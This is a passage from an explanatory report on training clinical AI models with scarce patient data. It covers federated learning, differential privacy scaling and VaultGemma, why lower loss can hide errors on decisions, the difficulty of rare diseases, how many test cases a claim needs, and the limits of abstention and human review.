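new parameters = sum over hospitals of (n_k / n) × parameters from hospital k

Here n_k is the number of patients at hospital k, and n is the total. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes how eight German university hospitals trained models on heart scans this way. They used 20 rounds of averaging, with 10 passes over the local data in each round.

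If federated training worked perfectly, each hospital would move along the data scaling curve as if it had everyone's records. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems. They had permission to pool the records for the study, so they could compare federated training with the real thing. Each model had 77 million parameters and read the first 24 hours of a stay. The researchers then used its output to predict 12 later events, such as death or the need for a ventilator. These are the average AUROCs:

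| Training | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Boston (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records, one pass | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| Federated, one pass | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Pooled records, one pass | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Own records, five passes with extra regularization | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |

Federated training came within 0.02 AUROC of pooled training at every site, and 5 to 10 rounds were enough. But it did no better than training on each hospital's own records. Even full pooling, which gave Chicago more than five times as many patients, raised AUROC there by only 0.02. Five passes over Chicago's own records, with some other changes to training, raised it by 0.03. With all these changes in place, pooling added less than 0.01 at any site.

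The result was better for hospitals with little data. When Burkhart and colleagues limited the number of local training examples, a model trained at the other two sites usually did better than a local model that had few examples. Local models caught up at roughly 3,000 examples.

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, found much the same in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Most of the clear gains were in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. AUROC rose by 0.37 at the smallest hospital, but that figure is very uncertain because the hospital had only 86 patients, about 17 of them in the test set. At another hospital, a federated neural network lowered AUROC by 0.09.

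### Different patients and different codes

Federated training can do harm when hospitals' patients differ too much. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, studied 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. For predicting death within a year, the best federated method had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.762 for the best pooled method and 0.747 for models trained separately at each site. The site in Haiti, which already had 13,456 of the patients, gained almost nothing from federated training. Its epidemic and treatment resources also differ from those elsewhere.

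To separate the two causes, Jackson and colleagues divided Brazilian patients into artificial sites and made the sites increasingly different. Federated models got worse as the differences grew, and separate models eventually outperformed them on the cancer task. A final stage of training on each site's own patients often helps because it lets a hospital keep what is useful from the shared model and adjust the rest.

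Hospitals also have to agree on what the data mean. Before Burkhart and colleagues could train a model, experts had to translate all three systems' records into a common format for intensive care. If the same code meant one blood test at one hospital and something else at another, averaging the models would mix up the two. Free text avoids the codes, but it also varies from one collection to another. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), one collection had much longer notes than the others, and another lacked the normal ranges for test results.

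Running the network also takes work. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* notes that slow hospitals can delay every round and that members must agree on who may start training and approve updates. In one network for skin cancer images, each experiment took several days.

Federated training weakens the second premise because it makes some records usable that no outside developer could collect. Developers still need permission, and a start-up has to persuade hospitals to run its software. On this evidence, the hospitals with the most records have the least to gain from taking part, even though their participation would help the others most.

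### The privacy guarantee

Shared parameters can still reveal information about the patients whose data trained the model. *Fed-XLM-R*, which describes a federated system for sorting mental health messages by urgency, cites a review that found most federated health systems had no formal privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy provides one. Take two training sets that are identical except that only one includes a particular patient. A training method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results:

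P(result with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the patient) + δ

The same must hold with the two training sets swapped. One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a neighbour's record was in the training set. However carefully the attacker studies the model, that estimate can rise to at most 73 percent if ε is 1, 88 percent if ε is 2 and 99.995 percent if ε is 10, ignoring δ.

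The standard way to train such a model changes two steps. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates the gradient, which describes how that example would shift the parameters. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the computer shrinks it to the limit, so that no single example can move the model far. This is clipping. The computer then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to hide each example's influence:

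update = average of clipped gradients + (σ / B) × random noise

B is the number of examples in the batch, and σ depends on how much privacy the developer wants. A large batch dilutes the noise.

### Why small datasets pay more for privacy

Noise added to protect privacy distorts results for small groups more than for large ones. To publish its number of diabetic patients under differential privacy with ε = 1, a hospital can add random noise of about one patient to the count. This shifts the diabetes rate by about one percentage point in a group of 100 patients, but by only about a thousandth of a point in a group of 100,000.

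Training also takes thousands of steps, and each use of a patient's data reduces that patient's privacy. With batches of 10,000, a hospital with 100,000 patients uses each patient's data about once every ten steps, compared with about once every thousand steps if there are 10 million patients. The smaller hospital must therefore use smaller batches, train for fewer steps or add more noise.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the effect on loss. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in hidden words in general text, using 18 levels of noise. They then calculated how much noise each combination of dataset size and ε would require, and used the measurements to forecast the loss. Each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens at a time. The table gives the forecast in nats at the point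 where more compute stops helping:

| People in the training data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Tightening ε from 64 to 1 raises the loss by 2.65 nats with 100,000 people but by only 0.16 with a billion. The model in the top left corner of the table has a loss of 7.28, a perplexity of about 1,450, so it has learned very little. Losses in the ε = 64 column nearly match those one row down in the ε = 4 column, so ten times as many people allow an ε 16 times smaller at about the same loss.

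Privacy protection raises the loss at a given amount of data, but it also makes the loss fall faster as data grows. In the column for ε = 1, the total loss falls with an average exponent of about 0.18, roughly twice the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found without privacy. (The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and compute also grows down the column.) Including more people adds information and dilutes the noise, so a shortage of records hurts more with strong privacy than in ordinary training.

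The best private models are also smaller than the best non-private ones, usually by a factor of at least ten. With data from 100,000 people and ε = 1, the best model is forecast to have about 5 million parameters, and extra compute is forecast to stop helping soon.

These forecasts may be optimistic for small datasets. McKenna and colleagues assume that each person can keep supplying new text, so the forecasts don't account for overfitting on repeated records. Losses would also differ on clinical data, but the advantage of size should remain because much of it comes from the privacy calculation. RAVEN's 902,000 training patients would put NYU Langone near the second row, and the 118 million patients selected for Comet would put Epic near the fourth.

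### VaultGemma

Google tested these methods at full scale by training VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, from scratch on a collection of 13 trillion tokens with ε of at most 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The team's scaling law predicted the final loss to within 1 percent.

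| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods rather than from privacy protection. The pattern still makes sense, because trivia depends on facts that few documents mention, and a method that limits each document's influence makes such facts hard to learn. A drug reaction seen in only a handful of patients would presumably be just as hard to learn about.

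In return, the researchers found no memorised text when they prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages, but they found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If a patient's notes filled ten sequences, the guarantee for that patient could be as weak as ε = 20. A hospital would need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's data together, which requires more noise or more patients.

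A hospital could reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by starting from a model trained on public text and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its own records. McKenna and colleagues call this approach often preferable in practice, though their scaling laws don't cover it. *VaultGemma* criticizes the approach for leaving any personal information in the public text unprotected. That criticism is fair for a general chatbot but matters less for a hospital whose main duty is to its own patients.

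### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What is shared | What is lost | Evidence on clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Rewritten, generated or invented records | Details and rare findings; rephrasing also gives up privacy | 4.6 million rephrased notes (Liu and colleagues); collapse over four generations (He and colleagues) |
| Federated training | Model parameters, after every round | Up to 0.02 AUROC compared with pooling in one study, and more where patients differ | 122,251 intensive care stays (Burkhart and colleagues); 22,234 people with HIV (Jackson and colleagues) |
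| Differential privacy | A model, or updates, with noise added during training | Accuracy, most of all with few patients | Little; the scaling laws and VaultGemma use general text |

Hospitals can also combine these methods. For example, those in a federation could add noise to their updates, and the combined size of their datasets would help protect patients.

A large holder of records could go further by training a generator with differential privacy and publishing the synthetic records. The privacy guarantee would cover those records too, because no use of a private model's output can weaken it. A start-up with no patients could then train on them without access to the originals. The noise added for privacy would remove many rare findings, and the table of private losses suggests that only a holder with tens of millions of patients could do this well. Epic and the NHS in England have that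 many, but a single hospital does not.

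## Whether lower loss means better decisions, and the problem of rare cases

The first four premises of the argument about scarce data concern how far a model's loss can fall. The fifth is that the loss reduction a field misses because its data is scarce would have improved important decisions. A lower test loss is useful to a hospital only if it helps staff judge things like which patients are likely to get worse overnight or which drug is safe for a patient, and a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at either.

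### How an average can hide a decision

Test loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose a discharge note has 1,000 tokens, and only one, a drug name, matters for the patient's safety. A new model lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on each of the other 999 tokens, but its probability for the right drug drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which adds 1.61 nats on that token. The average loss still falls by 0.048 nats. Conversely, raising the probability of the right drug from 0.5 to 0.9, and changing nothing else, lowers the average by only 0.0006 nats. This is far smaller than the random variation between training runs, so nobody would notice the improvement from the average loss alone.

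*CardioLM* (2026), a paper on language models for cardiology, points out that most words in medical letters aren't medical. Larger general models predict ordinary words well, so a single score for the whole letter can favour them over specialised models. The researchers therefore had another model pick out the medical terms first.

Lower loss is a less reliable sign of better decisions when records are long. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity predicts task scores well on short texts but poorly on long ones. LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on the tokens that depend on the longer context, does predict scores on long texts.

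Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved an extreme version of this for a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies some endless pattern correctly and with near certainty, it must copy some other long strings wrongly with an average loss close to zero. For example, if the string is 999 zeros followed by a one, a model that gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the correct final digit a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.0056 nats, yet it gets that last digit wrong. The researchers saw the same tendency, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A patient's record that lists the same drugs at fifty visits and a different drug at the fifty-first follows a similar pattern.

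Loss also depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a model with lower loss can be less accurate. A model that answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, always with 80 percent confidence, has a loss of 0.50 nats. A model that answers 85 percent correctly, always with 99 percent confidence, has a loss of 0.70 nats. Preferring the first model is defensible in medicine, because the second model's high confidence gives doctors no warning of its mistakes.

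### Two medical examples

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on general text, then on web pages chosen for their similarity to medical questions. During the second stage, perplexity on held-out medical text fell from 27.3 to 13.62, which is a 0.70 nat drop in loss. Over most of the same stage, average accuracy on three medical tests went from 29.9 to 30.0 percent.

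Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model learned how medical text reads without learning the facts needed to answer the test questions. They may well be right, but the experiment is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance. Two of the tests offer four answers per question and the third offers three, so guessing would score about 28 percent on average. A model scoring near that level could have learned something that the tests were too hard to detect. When the researchers fine-tuned models on each test's own training questions, the medical pages slightly raised average accuracy, from 36.2 to 37.0 percent. Lang1, the NYU Langone model, also predicted at about chance level until it had trained on labelled outcomes.

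The second example comes from coded records. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, trained models of five sizes to fill in hidden codes in the records of 2.3 million patients at 32 Japanese hospitals:

| Parameters | Test loss | Pretraining time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 8.22 | 14 |
| 4.7 million | 7.88 | 25 |
| 11 million | 6.10 | 54 |
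| 32 million | 5.93 | 107 |
| 101 million | 5.74 | 232 |

They then fine-tuned each model on 100 to 1,000 labelled patients to predict four events within a year. The best model for predicting a first diagnosis of high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease had 32 million or 101 million parameters. The best model for predicting a first prescription of amlodipine (for blood pressure) or pregabalin (for nerve pain) had 11 million, although its loss was 0.36 higher than the largest model's.

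Aratake and colleagues suggest that clinical guidelines largely determine who gets a drug, so a small model can learn the pattern. Their loss also adds together the errors for diagnoses, drugs and the patient's age, and the larger models may have improved mainly on the parts that don't help to predict prescriptions. The study varied the size of the model but not the number of patients. On nearly every task, by contrast, Comet's scores improved smoothly as its training loss fell.

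### How well loss predicts task scores in general

Researchers outside medicine have compared loss with scores on many more tasks, and they disagree about how close the link is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores rose and then dropped, jumped suddenly, followed no clear trend, or got worse as loss fell.

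The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. Models trained on one collection of web pages learned to answer questions in a conversation sooner than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. Some of the irregular results came from the experiments themselves. For example, one reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar.

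Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion at Apple. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped loss altogether. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy on 12 common tests followed a power law in compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

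C is compute, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. If extra compute halved the right-hand side, Q would rise from 50 to 71 percent, and halving it again would raise Q to 84 percent. When fitted to the smaller runs, the formula predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss and then converting it into a score adds up the errors of both steps. They excluded runs within 5 points of guessing from the fit because those scores were too noisy, and most of MedLLM's scores during its medical training were in that range.

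*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful rule for a hospital. Drawing on earlier work, it assumes that two models with the same perplexity have the same abilities if they trained on the same kind of data, even if their sizes and designs differ. There are exceptions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that in models trained on molecules, loss fell steadily with more data while scores varied widely from task to task. But if the rule is roughly right, a hospital that adds more of its own notes to the training data can take a fall in loss as a good sign. A hospital that adds notes from elsewhere has changed the kind of data, so it would do better to test the model directly on the task.

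### Labelled patients as a separate shortage

Most clinical predictions also need labelled patients, meaning patients with a known outcome that the model can learn from.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, measured how much they matter. They trained over a hundred models, with 20 million to 2.1 billion parameters, to fill in hidden stretches of heart, blood pressure and breathing traces from bedside monitors in MIMIC-III. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on top of it for eight tasks, such as predicting sepsis or death. Their measure was ranking error, which is 1 minus AUROC. Averaged over the tasks, it followed this formula:

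R = 1 / [2 + P^g / (A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−b))]

R is ranking error, N is the number of parameters, D is the hours of traces processed in pretraining, and P is the number of labelled patients per task. The fitted constants are A = 6,932, B = 19.4, a = 0.513, b = 0.050 and g = 0.296. With no labelled patients, R is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The small value of b means that extra pretraining helps slowly. Take a model with 180 million parameters, 1.6 million hours of pretraining and 2,000 labelled patients. The formula then gives:

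| Change | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.662 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.663 |
| Twice the pretraining hours | 0.665 |
| Twice the labelled patients | 0.685 |

Doubling the number of labelled patients helps about six times as much as doubling the pretraining. Even so, this model would need about 24,000 labelled patients to reach an AUROC of 0.75, more than three times as many as any of the eight tasks had.

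More pretraining can reduce the need for labelled data. For a model with 720 million parameters, the formula predicts that increasing pretraining from 120,000 to 36.3 million hours would cut the number of labelled patients needed for a ranking error of 0.32 from 4,986 to 1,949. This forecast is optimistic because the database held only about 398,000 hours for pretraining, so the model would need some 91 passes over the same recordings, and the formula has no term for overfitting. However, the formula did predict the ranking error of the 2.1-billion-parameter models, which Li and colleagues had left out of the fit, to within 0.9 percentage points on average.

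The large effect of labels may be partly due to the method, since a frozen model can't adapt to a task. The labels here also came from the patients' own records, without expert annotation. When labels can be obtained this way, they are scarce mainly because there are too few patients.

How many labels are enough depends heavily on the condition and the model. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, trained classifiers for 21 findings on chest X-rays and fitted a power law with a ceiling:

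AUROC(n) = α − β / n^γ

Here n is the number of X-rays that show the finding, and α is the ceiling. Each came with five normal X-rays for comparison. From runs with up to about 50 positive examples, they estimated how many it would take to reach an AUROC of 0.90. The table compares a model pretrained on ordinary photographs with one pretrained on about a million X-rays and their descriptions:

| Finding | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained on X-rays |
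|---|---|---|
| Scarring of the lungs | 2,545 | 8 |
| Fluid around the heart | over 1 million | 79 |
| High blood pressure in the lungs | over 1 million | 1,461 |
| Broken collarbone | over 1 million | over 1 million |

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive examples are often enough to predict how good a classifier will get, and sometimes enough to train a good one. The individual estimates are rough. For partial collapse of a lung, the curve predicted that 67 examples would be enough for an AUROC of 0.90, but the X-ray model reached only 0.81 with all available examples. It is also easier to distinguish a finding from a normal X-ray than from similar diseases.

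### Counting rare cases

Fifty positive examples of a common finding are easy to collect. If a condition appears in 1 of every 50,000 records, finding fifty takes 2.5 million records. This is how many cases the main collections of patient records would contain:

| Collection | Patients | Expected cases | Expected cases in a group that is a tenth of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 267,773 | 5 | 0.5 |
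| RAVEN (training data) | 902,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Foresight | 57 million | 1,140 | 114 |
| Comet | 118 million | 2,360 | 236 |

In MIMIC-IV, the smaller group would have a 59 percent chance of containing no cases. If it had none, a model trained on that data couldn't learn whether the condition looks different in those patients, no matter how many times it went over the data.

The loss curve would show almost none of this. Suppose each of the five MIMIC-IV patients has one token that names the condition, and a better model lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats. Averaged over 267 million tokens, the loss falls by less than a ten-millionth of a nat per token. A small predicted fall in loss is therefore poor evidence that more records would help little, because they could matter a great deal to patients with rare conditions.

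Some developers remove rare cases on purpose. To make training more stable, Aratake and colleagues deleted every diagnosis and drug code that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, which left 936 diagnoses. A condition that affects 1 in 50,000 people would affect fewer than 50 of their patients, so they would have kept its code only if it appeared more than 200 times per patient on average.

### Accuracy on rare diseases and small groups

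Language models recall common facts much better than rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on questions about a person or thing depends strongly on how many training documents mention it. The same work found that in one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily each time the number of parameters was multiplied, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). But *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that a large gap between common and rare facts remains in bigger models, and *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that rare facts stay hard to learn even with a lot of fine-tuning.

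Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested this on diagnosis. They took 2,000 published cases of genetic disease, gave each system a list of the patient's findings, and checked whether its first suggestion was right:

| System | Diseases in at least 1 in 100,000 people | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, specialised for medicine | 46.9% | 7.6% |
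| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Llama scored highest of eight small general models on the rarer diseases. DeepSeek scored nearly five times as high, so large general models can learn a good deal about rare diseases without a hospital's archive, though their training data may also have included some of these published cases. DeepSeek still missed almost four in five. The matching program did slightly better using only written descriptions of each disease, which suggests that organised knowledge can partly make up for a lack of patient data. Its score is uncertain because some descriptions draw on the same sources as the test cases. Under a stricter check for this overlap, the program's score fell to 5.2 percent.

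A disease that is rare in the population isn't necessarily rare in training text, and Jiang and colleagues had too few comparable diseases to separate the two kinds of rarity. A few diseases also account for many of the cases. Giving each disease equal weight reduces the gap for the small models from roughly tenfold or more to between twofold and sixfold.

Published cases tend to be tidier than hospital notes, so Eiz AlDin and Wu (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, built a test from the notes of 145 patients in MIMIC-IV. Current models did poorly on it too. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open models missed about 60 percent of the rare diseases.

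Good average results can also hide bad results for small groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 20 percent of patients in a group that makes up 2 percent of the total, and for 4 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 4.3 percent, which looks fine. Averages over different questions can mislead in the same way. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), models answered 21 clinical questions about patients' records. Their average accuracy was 93.7 percent on the easiest question and 62.8 percent on the hardest, where individual models scored from 4.7 to 98.7 percent.

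### How many test cases it takes

Scarce records limit testing as well as training. Suppose a model makes no errors on n independent test cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a condition in 1 of 50,000 records, it implies:

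| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Records needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 150 million |

The last row requires more patients than Comet's 118 million, even if every case were used for testing and none for training. A single error raises the number of cases required from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a perfect score on the 145 patients in *MIMIC-RD* would be consistent with an error rate of 2 percent.

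The cases also have to be independent. Ten admissions of one patient, or a hundred notes written from one clinic's template, provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,600 patients with very rare diseases to certify that a system is right 80 percent of the time on the 10 percent of cases where it is most confident, but the collection they used has 4,780.

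So even if a developer with few records built an excellent model for a rare condition, the developer might not be able to prove how good it is. General models, synthetic records and better training methods don't help much, because measuring how often a model is wrong about real patients requires data from real patients.

### Narrow use, abstention and human oversight

A weaker model can still be acceptable if a hospital limits how it is used. The simplest limit is to use it only for common events, such as readmission, where there are plenty of patients to train and test on. This works for many of the predictions hospitals want, but it leaves out patients with rare diseases. Another option is to have the model suggest several diagnoses for a doctor to consider, since including the correct diagnosis in a list is easier than ranking it first.

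A model can also abstain, answering only when it is confident. How much this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it is right in a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, then:

accuracy on the answered cases ≤ p / c (and never above 1)

Llama 3.1 8B was right on 4.6 percent of the rarer diseases. Even if it answered only a tenth of those cases, and its confidence scores picked out every correct answer, it would be right at most 46 percent of the time. Adjusting the scores can't raise that limit, because there are too few correct answers. DeepSeek was right on 22.4 percent, which is more than enough correct answers to fill that tenth.

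Abstention worked much better for the matching program. Among rarer-disease cases, it was right 74 to 81 percent of the time on the tenth where its first suggestion was furthest ahead of its second. With a single cut-off for all patients, whether their disease was common or rare, 71 percent of its confident answers were right. It marked no answers as confident for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but did so for about a quarter of those with more than fifteen. Yet its suggestions were nearly as accurate for the first group as for patients with eight to eleven findings. A rule like this excludes people at their first appointment or in clinics that record less detail.

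Human oversight has a similar weakness with rare conditions. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of a model's mistakes would reduce an error rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But a family doctor with 2,000 patients has only about a 4 percent chance of having one with a condition that affects 1 in 50,000 people, so few reviewers would know the condition well enough to catch the mistake. Showing that the doctor and the model together reach 1 in 1,000 would take the same 3,000 cases without an error.

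Abstaining can also make a doctor's judgment worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model. The clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital that relies on abstention therefore needs to test how its doctors react when the model gives no answer, as well as how accurate the model's answers are.
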